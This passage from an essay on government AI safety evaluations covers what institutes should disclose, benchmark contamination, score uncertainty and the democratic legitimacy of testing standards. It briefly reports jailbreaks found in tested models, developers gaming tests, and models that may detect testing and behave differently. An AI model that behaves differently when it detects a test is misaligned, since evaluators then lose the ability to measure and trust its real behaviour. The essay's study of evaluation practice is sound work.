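The American guidance is more technical. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The guide is mainly for technical staff and covers how to choose and run benchmarks, and how to analyse and report the results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), evaluators should record settings such as how much reasoning effort a model was allowed, and fix a budget for each system, for example 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). These details can change the result, because a model may fail a task on a small budget and complete it on a large one.

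A list of evaluation settings would be of little use to an administrator. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers, because evaluation results are increasingly used in regulatory compliance and insurance.

The Network's members agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand an evaluation's headline findings. They also agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. These points came out of a meeting with industry that US CAISI hosted in December 2025, and the Network published them in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

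In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published fuller guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to keep complete logs of what a model received and produced, along with the model version, the code and the settings. An institute can show these records to reviewers only if it has kept them. The guidance does not cover red-teaming, agent tests, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results, which is what most readers need help with.

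The most demanding standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The checklist is meant for developers, but a government institute could use it too.

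STREAM overlaps a good deal with the Canadian list and adds several items that make it harder for evaluators to fit their conclusions to the results. Under STREAM, evaluators should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. They should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean, say how long they had to interpret them before the model's release, and print at least one sample question.

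STREAM stresses that it grades the reporting and not the test, so a full report of a bad test could still get top marks. None of its 28 criteria covers conflicts of interest, which the much shorter Canadian list includes. An institute that wants to persuade outsiders could use STREAM's criteria where they fit, add a statement of interests, and open with a page in plain English.

### Dangerous questions and leaked tests

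None of these standards requires evaluators to publish everything. ISED would hold back datasets with dangerous contents, techniques for attacking models, and test questions that might end up in a model's training data. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 policy adds manipulation of the tests, commercial confidentiality and national security as reasons to withhold details. Each reason covers only some details of an evaluation, so an institute should say which reason applies to each thing it withholds.

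Evaluators can most easily defend withholding hazardous content. A set of questions and correct answers about making a nerve agent is a partial manual for making one, and a working jailbreak lets people get the same help from a model. But it isn't dangerous to reveal how many questions there were, who wrote them, how the testers scored the answers, or how well human experts did.

Evaluators can show even the questions in part. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps blacked out. A reader can still see that the question demands a detailed protocol, and they include a note that its difficulty is roughly average for the test. ISED suggests that evaluators could make up examples for the same purpose. Evaluators could also describe a secret test set using the template in *Guidance and Templates for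 Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft that applies to both public and non-public datasets.

The score itself is a harder case, because a would-be attacker could learn from it which model is unusually good at helping with pathogens. Usually the institute tells the developer first, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. This doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because a repair won't reach the copies people already have. The institute may then have to withhold the precise finding for much longer and get someone else to confirm it.

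McCaslin and colleagues make a similar proposal for developers, who should give any sensitive details they leave out of a report to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. An institute that did the testing itself cannot vouch for its own work, so it needs a security-cleared reviewer from outside the project, preferably one it did not choose. The reviewer should state what they read, which tests they reran and where they disagreed with the testers, because a bare assurance that an expert has reviewed the work adds little to the institute's own word.

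Contamination happens when test questions get into the data used to train later models, which may then score well because they were trained on the answers. This is a good reason to hide the questions and answers until the institute retires the test, but not to hide the method or the scores. Evaluators can put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, into a published test and later check whether a model was trained on it, which can reveal a leak but not prevent one.

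ISED suggests publishing part of a test and holding back the rest as a control. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on held-out ones of the same difficulty, the published ones have probably leaked into its training data. ISED warns that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the test, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

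An evaluator can disclose a lot about a benchmark without releasing its questions. DualChem, a recent benchmark that the company Scale AI built with US CAISI, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale also disclosed which subjects the questions cover and that reviewers with doctoral-level expertise had checked them, but outsiders still have to trust that the questions are good.

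A held-out test is a better substitute for publication if outsiders can use it without seeing it. NIST launched a programme roughly like this in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Participants can submit a model and learn how it performs on hidden datasets, or submit a dataset and learn how leading models perform on it. A critic who thought an institute's questions were too easy could contribute harder ones. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test for the dangers that most worry governments. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks and make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified data.

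Gaming, unlike contamination, is deliberate. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to refuse those and little else, and one that knows the test conditions can train the model to recognise them. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. The weakness was that the test was predictable, not that the emissions limits were public, which they had to be. Researchers helped to expose the fraud by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

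An institute should likewise keep its current questions and attack prompts secret, and vary them, but publish the types of task, the scoring and the results. A developer that prepares for an announced type of test may simply make its model safer. Secrecy is also not a complete defence because, as the Network warns in its July guidance, a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

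### Commercial confidence and national security

A developer that hands over an unreleased model has secrets to protect, such as its launch date and the design of its safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute uses code names for companies and for each pre-release test, and limits access to staff who need it.

Many of these secrets lose their value at launch. After that, commercial confidentiality still covers technical details that a rival could copy, but not the model's name, the date of the test or the fact that the safeguards failed. Publishing a bad result may reduce the developer's sales, but the customers it would lose have the most reason to want the information. The British government named GPT-6 Astra when doing so served its interests, and NIST lists a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, among US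 CAISI's evaluations.

A developer embarrassed by published results may withhold its next model. The best way to avoid this is for the developer and the institute to agree before testing starts what the institute will publish and when, so that neither can bargain over publication once it has seen the result. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their own evaluations with outside bodies such as government institutes. The second of Canada's three layers therefore already partly exists, and the public layer is weaker.

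National security information includes what a government knows about particular terrorists or hostile states, and sometimes the details of a weakness they could exploit. UK AISI says that detailed risk models, which describe how a capability could lead to harm, often require such information. Some findings may be too sensitive to share even with the developer, and the institute was still working out how to disclose them when it wrote *Early lessons*.

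Outsiders cannot see what this reason protects, so an institute can easily overuse it. It rarely justifies hiding the general type of risk, the form of the test, the margin of error or the testers' interests. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US already tests models in classified settings with specialists from several agencies. These specialists may have the clearance and skill to review an evaluation, provided they took no part in it.

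### What a score of 83 out of 100 means

None of the five reasons covers the margin of error, but readers can easily misinterpret a score without it. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If evaluators drew many sets of 100 similar questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on such questions.

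ISED compares the first model with a second that gets 87 right, but doesn't give the second model's interval. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate intervals for percentages, reproduces ISED's figures for the first model and gives about 79% to 92% for the second. The two intervals overlap, so ISED says there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

That conclusion is correct here, but the overlap between the intervals does not prove it. If the second model had got 93 right, its interval would have been about 86% to 97%, which still overlaps with the first model's. Yet two equally good models would differ by ten or more correct answers only about 3% of the time. Comparing two models requires calculating the uncertainty of the difference between their scores.

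Suppose that each model answered its own random sample of 100 questions. The standard error of the gap is then:

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The 95% interval is the observed gap of 4 points, plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error. It runs from about −6 to +14 points, which includes zero. Two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points about 43% of the time, so chance could easily produce a gap this large.

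Evaluators usually give both models the same questions, so the two samples are not independent and the calculation above can be misleading. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. From totals of 83 and 87, a reader can work out that the second model got four more of these questions right than the first, but not how many there were. The split could be four to none, or 14 to ten.

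If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. One model or the other would win all four about one time in eight, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen more than half the time. Neither result meets the usual 5% threshold, but winning all four is much stronger evidence that the models differ.

With a slightly larger gap, the paired comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose the second model had scored 89, winning six questions and losing none. If the models were equally good, the chance of one model winning all six would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Someone who saw only the totals and treated them as independent samples would put the chance of a gap at least this large at about 22%, and might wrongly dismiss a real difference.

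Outsiders can make the paired comparison only if the institute publishes item-level results, which show whether each model got each question right. The institute can keep the questions secret and identify each one by number. It should assign the numbers at random, so that a developer who logged the questions in the order they arrived can't use that order to match them to the results. UK AISI has also raised the idea of "non-logging guarantees" from developers to protect its tests.

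Item-level results can also help researchers see which questions were hard. NIST AI 800-3 estimated question difficulty from the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. Executive Gov explains that the report separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions more generally. On the fixed set, a score of 87 is better than one of 83, apart from variation between runs. The Canadian interval concerns the wider class of questions, which is usually what people care about.

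The interval matters most when a score falls close to a threshold. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, the evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. On a test of 100 questions, a model that scored 55% would have an interval of about 45% to 64%. Because that range extends above 60%, the evaluators should not claim to have ruled out the danger. The interval also doesn't cover every kind of error. If the model had seen the questions before, or the testers had elicited its abilities poorly, its true ability could lie well outside the interval.

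### Who should see what

The table below applies these arguments to a test of a new model's dangerous capabilities. "Trusted reviewers" are people with the necessary clearance and a stated role, such as outside scientists or staff at an allied country's institute.

| Information | Public | Trusted reviewers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and risk model | A plain account, without intelligence material | Everything | Everything that is not classified |
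| Model name, version and settings | From the model's release | Before release | Before release |
| Number, type and origin of questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions and answers | Redacted or invented examples; harmless questions once the test is retired | All, on secure premises | Examples, while the test is in use |
| Scores and margins of error | Yes, after time for repairs if the result is hazardous | Immediately | Immediately |
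| Item-level results | Right or wrong, with random question numbers | Matched to the questions | Same as the public |
| Jailbreaks and attack prompts | The general type and the effort required | All | All that it needs for repairs |
| Conflicts of interest and terms of access | Yes | The full agreement | Its own agreement |
| What the institute withheld, and why | A list with reasons | The withheld material | A list with reasons |

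The last row makes the others easier to trust. If the institute says it has withheld the attack prompts because they are dangerous, readers can judge whether that reason is plausible and can ask a reviewer to confirm it.

Before UK AISI gets access to a model, it writes down its methods, how it will score and analyse the results, and the headline statements it expects to make. It calls this preregistration. If it lodged each preregistration with an outside reviewer before testing began, the reviewer could later say whether the testers had changed their plans after seeing the results. This would not require AISI to publish dangerous questions or tell developers in advance what it would test.

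### What UK AISI had published by the end of 2025

UK AISI's 2024 policy of keeping its methods confidential was too broad, and the institute soon became more open in practice, releasing its Inspect software and explaining publicly how it approaches elicitation and scoring. In *Early lessons* it said it needed to find a way to disclose enough for people to trust its results without revealing its full methodology, which is a more reasonable aim than blanket confidentiality.

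In the policy, the institute also said it aimed to publish a "select portion" of its results, but it did not explain how it would choose them. By late 2024 it had reported on tests of four models from major companies. Then, in November and December, the British and American institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Each report named the model and appeared shortly after its release.

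The business magazine Raconteur later summarised the findings. o1 performed about as well overall as an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research, but the testers found several ways to jailbreak it. A company could connect these findings to whichever of the two models it used. Raconteur said these were the only detailed evaluations of named models that the institute had published by then. Ministers said in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models.

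In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing but did not name the models. Anonymity protects voluntary access and avoids giving criminals a list of the models with the weakest safeguards. It also does little harm when readers want to know whether AI systems in general are becoming more dangerous, as a minister planning a budget or a law might. But anonymous results don't help a hospital choose between two products, or an MP find out whether a particular company repaired a fault.

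Combined totals leave out even more, including how each model performed. Raconteur reports that 22 anonymous models faced 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them do illicit tasks, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. All of the models proved vulnerable. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, but that average would be the same whether the models were equally weak or a few accounted for most of the failures.

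The institute could have told readers more while still withholding the companies' names. It could have used the same pseudonym for each model in every report and published item-level results under it. Outsiders could then have made paired comparisons and followed a model from one test to the next. The institute could have released the names after a fixed period, unless it gave a specific reason for delay. It has gone back to naming models in its 2026 reports on cyber-attack capabilities.

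## Why publishing results may not be enough

Suppose UK AISI published everything it safely could about a test, including the model's name, the method, the margins of error and a list of what it had withheld. A hospital administrator reads the report and learns that the testers would have raised an alarm only if the model could break into a large company's network without human help. She worries instead that an amateur could use the model to get into a small, badly defended clinic. She thinks the institute applied the wrong standard, but she had no part in choosing it, and nobody has to answer her if she objects.

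### The argument in numbered premises

Her complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. When an institute publishes an evaluation, people learn what it decided and, if the report is thorough, why.
2. Publication does not by itself give them a say in the standards behind the evaluation, or a way to contest those standards.
3. An evaluation is legitimate only if the people exposed to the risk had a say in its standards or can contest them.
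4. Therefore, publication alone cannot make an evaluation legitimate.

"Standards" here means which dangers to test for and how much risk is too much. Contesting a standard, as opposed to just criticising it in a newspaper, requires somebody to consider the objection, reply with reasons and have the power to change the standard.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is only a concession about what publication achieves, and premise 2 is close to true by definition. Premise 3 is the most open to dispute, because anyone who thinks that an evaluation only has to be correct, or that a minister's approval is enough, will reject it.

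### What people can do with a published result

Premise 2 still needs some defence, because publication does help people object. The question is how much it helps if they have no other power.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and the media, made the best-known case against relying on transparency in *Seeing without knowing* (2016). *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises three of their criticisms: people who favour transparency tend to confuse seeing a system with understanding it, assume it will stay the same while others examine it, and forget that the people looking at it may be subject to it. Ananny and Crawford were writing about algorithms in general, but each point applies to a published evaluation. Most readers can't interpret a score on a virology test, the developer may update the model a month later,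 and a patient who reads the report still can't choose the hospital's software.

Publishing information that people cannot use may make things worse. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that it can create a false sense of control and shift responsibility onto users. For example, if criminals used a model to attack the clinic, officials might tell the administrator that the test results had been available.

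If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, an institute could publish everything it saw and still not know how the model behaves in ordinary use. Rost points out that even full access to the model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

Information is much more useful to people who can act on it. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers had no built-in way to warn one another about bad employers. Researchers built a separate tool, Turkopticon, that let workers share these warnings, and workers used what they learned to press for better jobs. A published evaluation can similarly help a hospital choose between two models, but it gives much less power to the hospital's patients, who don't make that choice.

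Jonathan Fox's *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) questions whether openness leads to accountability. Fox argues that exposure may not affect the shameless, because transparency is supposed to work through shame. He distinguishes "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution behaves, from "opaque" transparency, which does not, and "soft" accountability, where an institution has to answer for its conduct, from "hard" accountability, where it can also face sanctions. An institute can therefore publish clear reports on its evaluations without having to answer for them.

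Even campaigners for openness accept that it has limits. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which grades AI developers on how much they disclose, says that organisations often keep bad practices unless a broad public movement or a government puts pressure on them. A government institute is itself part of the government, so at least some of the pressure on it has to come from elsewhere.

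Publication is still useful. At a workshop described by Stanford Ethics in Society, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani suggested that people need to see how developers build AI before anyone can work out where the public should intervene. The same is true of testing, because people can't contest a threshold they don't know about.

### Why knowing best does not settle who decides

The philosopher David Estlund offers one reason to accept premise 3. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy". People defer to a doctor's greater knowledge, but the doctor's right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent.

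Estlund holds that a political justification has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including many mistaken ones, but he gives no weight to crazy or vicious objections. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that educated people may share traits that distort their moral judgement, and that citizens can reasonably worry about this without being sure it is true.

An AI evaluator can know more than anyone else about what a model can do and still have no special claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. People who have spent their careers studying catastrophes may also give less weight to fraud or harassment than the victims would. A victim could reasonably suspect this even if the evaluators were impartial.

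### Four conditions from health care

Health services have a similar problem. They cannot pay for every treatment, and people disagree about whether to help the sickest patients first or do the most good overall. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed an approach, "accountability for reasonableness", by which a health service could still reach decisions that people on both sides would accept as fair. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the approach's four conditions in full. The table applies them to AI evaluations.

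| Condition | In health care | In an AI evaluation | Does publishing results meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Decisions rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant | The institute has such reasons for its choice of dangers and thresholds | No, though readers can judge any reasons it gives |
| Publicity | The public can see the decisions and the reasons for them | The institute publishes its standards and reasons as well as its scores | Yes, if it includes the reasons |
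| Revisions and appeals | People can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it | People can challenge a standard and get a reply, and the institute can change it | No |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the other conditions hold | Somebody checks that the institute keeps to its procedures | No |

An institute has to ration testing much as a health service rations medicine, because staff who are studying cyber-attacks are not studying fraud. *Who decides who goes first* (2025) observes that any allocation of health resources leaves winners and losers, and that the choice of decision-maker can itself make the process more or less fair. In February 2025, the British government announced that it was removing bias from UK AISI's focus. People who thought that biased AI was the greater danger learned that they had lost, but had no procedure for appealing.

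Daniels and Sabin do not insist that the public take part in decisions. Some people would argue that the public is owed good reasons rather than a say, and that an institute has therefore done its duty if it publishes good enough reasons. Rost's definition of legitimacy fits this view, because it requires reasons but not participation.

But an institute can't easily tell whether its reasons pass that test. Ontario faced this problem when expert panels helped run its programme for cutting hospital waiting times. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative* found that most panels used similar reasons, including scientific evidence, but that the public took no part in the decisions. Nobody could therefore know whether the public would have chosen the same reasons or applied them in the same way.

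This is the best argument for premise 3. An institute needs to hear from people who are free to reject its standards, even if it believes that fair-minded people would accept them.

### Whose idea of safety

In July 2023, four months before Britain created its AI Safety Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published an article in *Science* called "AI safety on whose terms?". Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach to AI safety and wanted researchers to study AI as part of the social systems in which people use it. For instance, whether a model endangers a clinic depends partly on how quickly the clinic's staff fix weaknesses in their software, which a laboratory test of the model doesn't measure.

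The British government accepted some of this from the start. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) notes that the document introducing the institute called for "sociotechnical infrastructure" to understand the risks of advanced AI. If Lazar and Nelson are right, people outside the laboratory should help to set the standards because they bear the risk and also know things the testers don't. The account of the Stanford workshop makes a similar point about community groups, which it says much AI safety work has left out.

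Some people think widening the definition of safety is a mistake. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complaining that it confuses threats to civilisation with the question of who appears in AI-generated pictures. He has a point, since an institute that tests for too many things may do all of it badly. But his complaint is also about whose standards should apply. If an institute with a very broad remit published all its results, Solana would have the same grievance as the administrator, because he still couldn't change the standards he was reading about.

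### Elected ministers already supply a mandate

Many people will argue that the public has already had a say through elections. Voters choose a government, ministers set up an institute and its staff work out the details. Governments don't normally hold referendums on technical standards, such as the safety margin of a bridge.

Estlund's work partly supports this reply. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says he does not rule out legitimate bosses. He believes democratic decisions can bind people who disagree with them, because democracy does better than chance and reasonable people can accept it as a way of deciding. So an elected minister has a better claim than a virologist to decide how much risk the country should run, and an institute that follows the minister's instructions has some of the minister's authority.

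Democratic authorisation weakens as decisions become more detailed. Of the six arrangements for governing AI that Rost compares, the EU's AI Act has the strongest authorisation, having passed through the European Parliament after extensive public consultation. But the Act leaves European standards bodies to turn ideas such as fairness and human oversight into technical specifications, and Rost argues that their work lacks the same democratic backing. UK AISI lacks even a statutory basis. A voter who wanted to change one of its thresholds could do so only through a general election, which the issue would be unlikely to decide.

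Delegation is a normal and proper part of government, but it works best when people can challenge what the delegates decide. An election does not cover that part of premise 3. It also gives people abroad no say. A Kenyan who is exposed to a model tested in London has no vote in Britain, so a British minister's mandate can't substitute for her consent.

### What matters is getting the right answer

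Another reply is that a correct warning from a closed committee is better than a mistaken one from an open meeting. The economist Bryan Caplan put the general point to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason for putting someone in charge than "because there are more of us".

Legitimacy is different from correctness, however. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* notes that people can accept an acquittal after a fair trial as legitimate even if they think it was wrong. Estlund argues that a jury's verdict binds the jailer whether or not it is correct, but only because trials tend to reach the right answer. If courts decided cases at random, their verdicts would deserve little respect.

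Public involvement that made tests less accurate would also make them less legitimate. Even openness can do some damage. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses the argument that experts who must justify themselves in public will invent reasons that sound good. Worse, he thinks, they may stop using their expertise and act only on reasons that outsiders can follow. For example, an evaluator might rely on a multiple-choice test because its score is easier to defend than an experienced virologist's judgement.

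The strength of the reply depends on how much the experts know. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter notes that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise does not exist. Chemists can check whether a model's instructions for making a poison would work, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how likely a future model is to escape human control. An institute's claim to know best is therefore strong on the first question and much weaker on the second. Its expertise cannot settle how much risk is acceptable in either case.

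Caplan suspected that Estlund's appeal to "general acceptability" was close to a circular defence of democracy. An institute could fall into similar circularity by deciding that fair-minded people are the ones who agree with it. It can avoid this by hearing objections from real people instead of imagining what reasonable people would say.

### Advice needs less consent than an order

Estlund's argument concerns the right to make laws and force people to obey them. He says that people forming their own opinions about justice may use whatever sources they think best, even if those sources are not acceptable to everyone. An institute that only informs people seems to be one of those sources, so, like an encyclopaedia, it would not need people's consent.

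This is the strongest reply to premise 3, at least on consent. UK AISI's findings are not binding, so a lenient threshold does not allow the sale of a dangerous product that the law would otherwise have blocked. Asking every group exposed to a model to agree to the standards for an exploratory study would be excessive.

The case for a right to contest a standard is stronger, because ministers rely on findings that the people affected can't check. The institute can consider a serious objection and reply in writing with fairly little effort, and the reply may improve the next test.

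If Britain creates the regulator that MPs have proposed, UK AISI's thresholds could in effect become part of an order to withdraw a product. A developer could then appeal against a threshold for being too strict, and people exposed to the model should be able to challenge the threshold for being too lax. But developers are more likely to get a right to challenge thresholds, because a withdrawal order affects them directly.

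### Security tests cannot be designed in public

According to the Ugandan study, the health-care model's publicity condition means that "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". A hospital committee can follow this rule because it does not usually need to keep its plans from a hostile state. The model was not designed for cases where openness creates a security risk, such as an open meeting about the best way to test an AI model's knowledge of nerve agents, which would be useful to terrorists.

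Much of an institute's work can be checked in private. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points to finance, where outside auditors get extensive access to a company's records and keep them confidential. The paper calls for an independent board to set standards for AI audits, so that auditors can examine developers without publishing their secrets. Outside auditors could examine an institute under the same arrangement.

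But an auditor can confirm that the institute applied its threshold correctly without showing that the threshold was the right one. Manheim and colleagues recognise that auditing is not enough on its own and call for ongoing engagement with the public, developers and regulators as the standards develop.

The security reply is strongest for test questions and attack methods, and weakest for the broader choices. A government can ask in public whether it should test for attacks on small clinics as well as on large companies, or how confident it should be before it reassures people. These questions involve value judgements, and people can answer them without knowing how to make a weapon. Where even the type of threat is secret, a few people with security clearance from outside the institute could challenge the standard on the public's behalf. This would be much less good than a public debate,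 but better than leaving the testers to judge their own choices.

### Why "may not" is safer than "cannot"

The numbered argument's conclusion that publication alone *cannot* make an evaluation legitimate would be true only if premise 3 held for every evaluation, which it does not.

Suppose an institute finds that a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. It publishes its method and a redacted account of the result, and independent chemists with the necessary clearance confirm the result. Hardly anyone disputes that a model that gives such instructions is dangerous. People have good reason to accept the finding, even though they had no say in the standard and have no procedure for contesting it.

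Suppose a government institute reports that a model's ability to write political propaganda is "within acceptable limits". People disagree about what those limits should be, and the testers cannot settle that disagreement with their knowledge of the model. Publishing the score and the threshold would not give someone who rejects the threshold a good reason to accept the verdict.

Premise 3 should therefore be narrower. An evaluation needs public involvement or a way for people to challenge it when its standards rest on values that reasonable people dispute, and when others will rely heavily on the result. So publishing results might not make an evaluation legitimate, and each case has to be judged separately.

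To dismiss an evaluation, a critic has to identify a disputed standard that affected the result and show that the people exposed to the risk had no way to challenge it. It isn't enough that the institute consulted nobody. The institute can't answer a criticism that meets this test by publishing more scores.

The disagreement is partly about words. Rost treats people's power to challenge decisions as a requirement separate from legitimacy, "non-domination", and might say that an evaluation with well-justified standards was legitimate but left people in the institute's power. The administrator would have the same complaint whether the problem was called illegitimacy or domination.

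### Whether openness makes people more accepting

All of this concerns normative legitimacy. Researchers can test the effect of openness on perceived legitimacy by giving different people different amounts of information.

Experiments on whether transparency increases legitimacy have had mixed results. In *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht reported an experiment on priority-setting in public health care. Telling people more about how the decisions were made tended to weaken their general trust in health care, perhaps because it reminded them that health services ration treatment. After a further experiment, published in 2014, she and three colleagues described the link between transparency and perceived legitimacy as "context-bound".

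René Kizilcec (2016) found that the amount of information people receive can also affect their trust. He studied students on an online course who marked one another's work, with software calculating the final grade, and gave each student one of three levels of explanation. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Too much detail removed this benefit. The explanation made no difference to trust among students who got roughly the grade they expected.

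More information doesn't always help people to judge, either. In a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. Only some could see how the model reached its figures. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates, but were no more inclined to follow them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at spotting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

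Evidence from a real institution is more favourable to openness. Israel has a national committee that advises on which treatments its public health service should fund. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* analysed public discussion of the committee and found steady support for it, mainly because people saw it as professional, objective and transparent. No statute obliges the committee to publish its decisions or reasons, so defenders of expert-led testing could argue that an advisory body can be widely accepted without formal guarantees of openness. But the committee also has an appeals procedure, and people can take cases to the Supreme Court, so its standing doesn't show what publication would achieve alone. And because the study was not an experiment, it cannot separate the effect of transparency from that of the committee's expertise.

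None of these studies involved a government test of an AI model. Even a study that did could not show that publication gave people good reason to accept the result, because it would measure only perceived legitimacy. That could rise if a reassuring summary misled people about a badly designed test, and fall if a full account of the test's flaws led them to judge it correctly.

A more useful experiment would give people reports on both good and bad evaluations and measure whether openness helped them tell the two apart. The researchers would first have to decide which evaluations were good, using a normative standard that no survey could supply.

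## Where value judgements enter the criteria and benchmarks

The hospital administrator objected to the point at which the testers would have raised an alarm, but they had already made several other choices that she could have questioned just as reasonably. The table lists eight choices in an invented evaluation, in which UK AISI tests whether a new model would help criminals break into small organisations such as clinics. Each choice has a technical side, where evidence can show that an answer is wrong, and a side that depends on what people value. The last column is partly an inference from how the institute describes its work.

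| Choice | Technical question | Value judgement | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in scope | Could AI plausibly make this crime easier? | Does it matter more than the other harms that staff could study? | Ministers set the remit; the institute sets priorities within it |
| Risk model | How do break-ins at clinics happen? | Which victims and attackers deserve most attention? | Institute staff, with help from security agencies |
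| Property measured | Can a test isolate it? | Should the test cover what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards let through? | Institute staff |
| Tasks | Do they resemble real attacks? | Whose systems and languages should they represent? | Institute staff and contractors, or the authors of a public benchmark |
| Baseline | How well do people do without the model? | Which comparison is fair? | Institute staff |
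| Elicitation | Which prompts and settings raise the score? | How determined an attacker should the test allow for? | Institute staff, within their budget and the access they get |
| Scoring | Does the marking agree with expert opinion? | Are false alarms or missed attacks worse? | Institute staff, or the benchmark's authors |
| Threshold | How well does a score predict real break-ins? | How much risk is acceptable? | The institute, if it states a threshold; developers and ministers decide what follows |

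The institute's staff make most of these choices, and many are too small to put to a minister. But their effects accumulate, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell which choices affected it.

### Which harms to test for

In its 2024 agenda, the AI Safety Institute planned to test for misuse of AI in cyber-attacks and in chemical and biological weapons, for effects on society, and for dangers from systems that act on their own. It also planned to test developers' safeguards. It said it had chosen risks that were "significant and plausible" and that its staff or partners could study. Experts can judge whether a risk is plausible, but whether it is significant depends partly on whose losses matter most. If an institute studies only what its staff know about, its early hiring decisions will affect its priorities for years.

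The work on society included a study of bias in career advice. Staff invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied their sex or their parents' jobs (a proxy for social class). They set up a language model as the teenager's "friend", as some apps do, and had it recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time.

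The institute measured a gap of 80 percentage points in the first recommendation, but to call that gap bias, it had to judge that parents' jobs should not affect the advice. It chose to test career advice because the harm would show up in the user's earnings. Someone content in a lower-paid career might dispute that view of harm. The institute did not say how small the gap would have to be for the advice to count as fair.

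A year later, the UK government renamed the institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its focus. It also created a team that would work with the Home Office to study the criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse.

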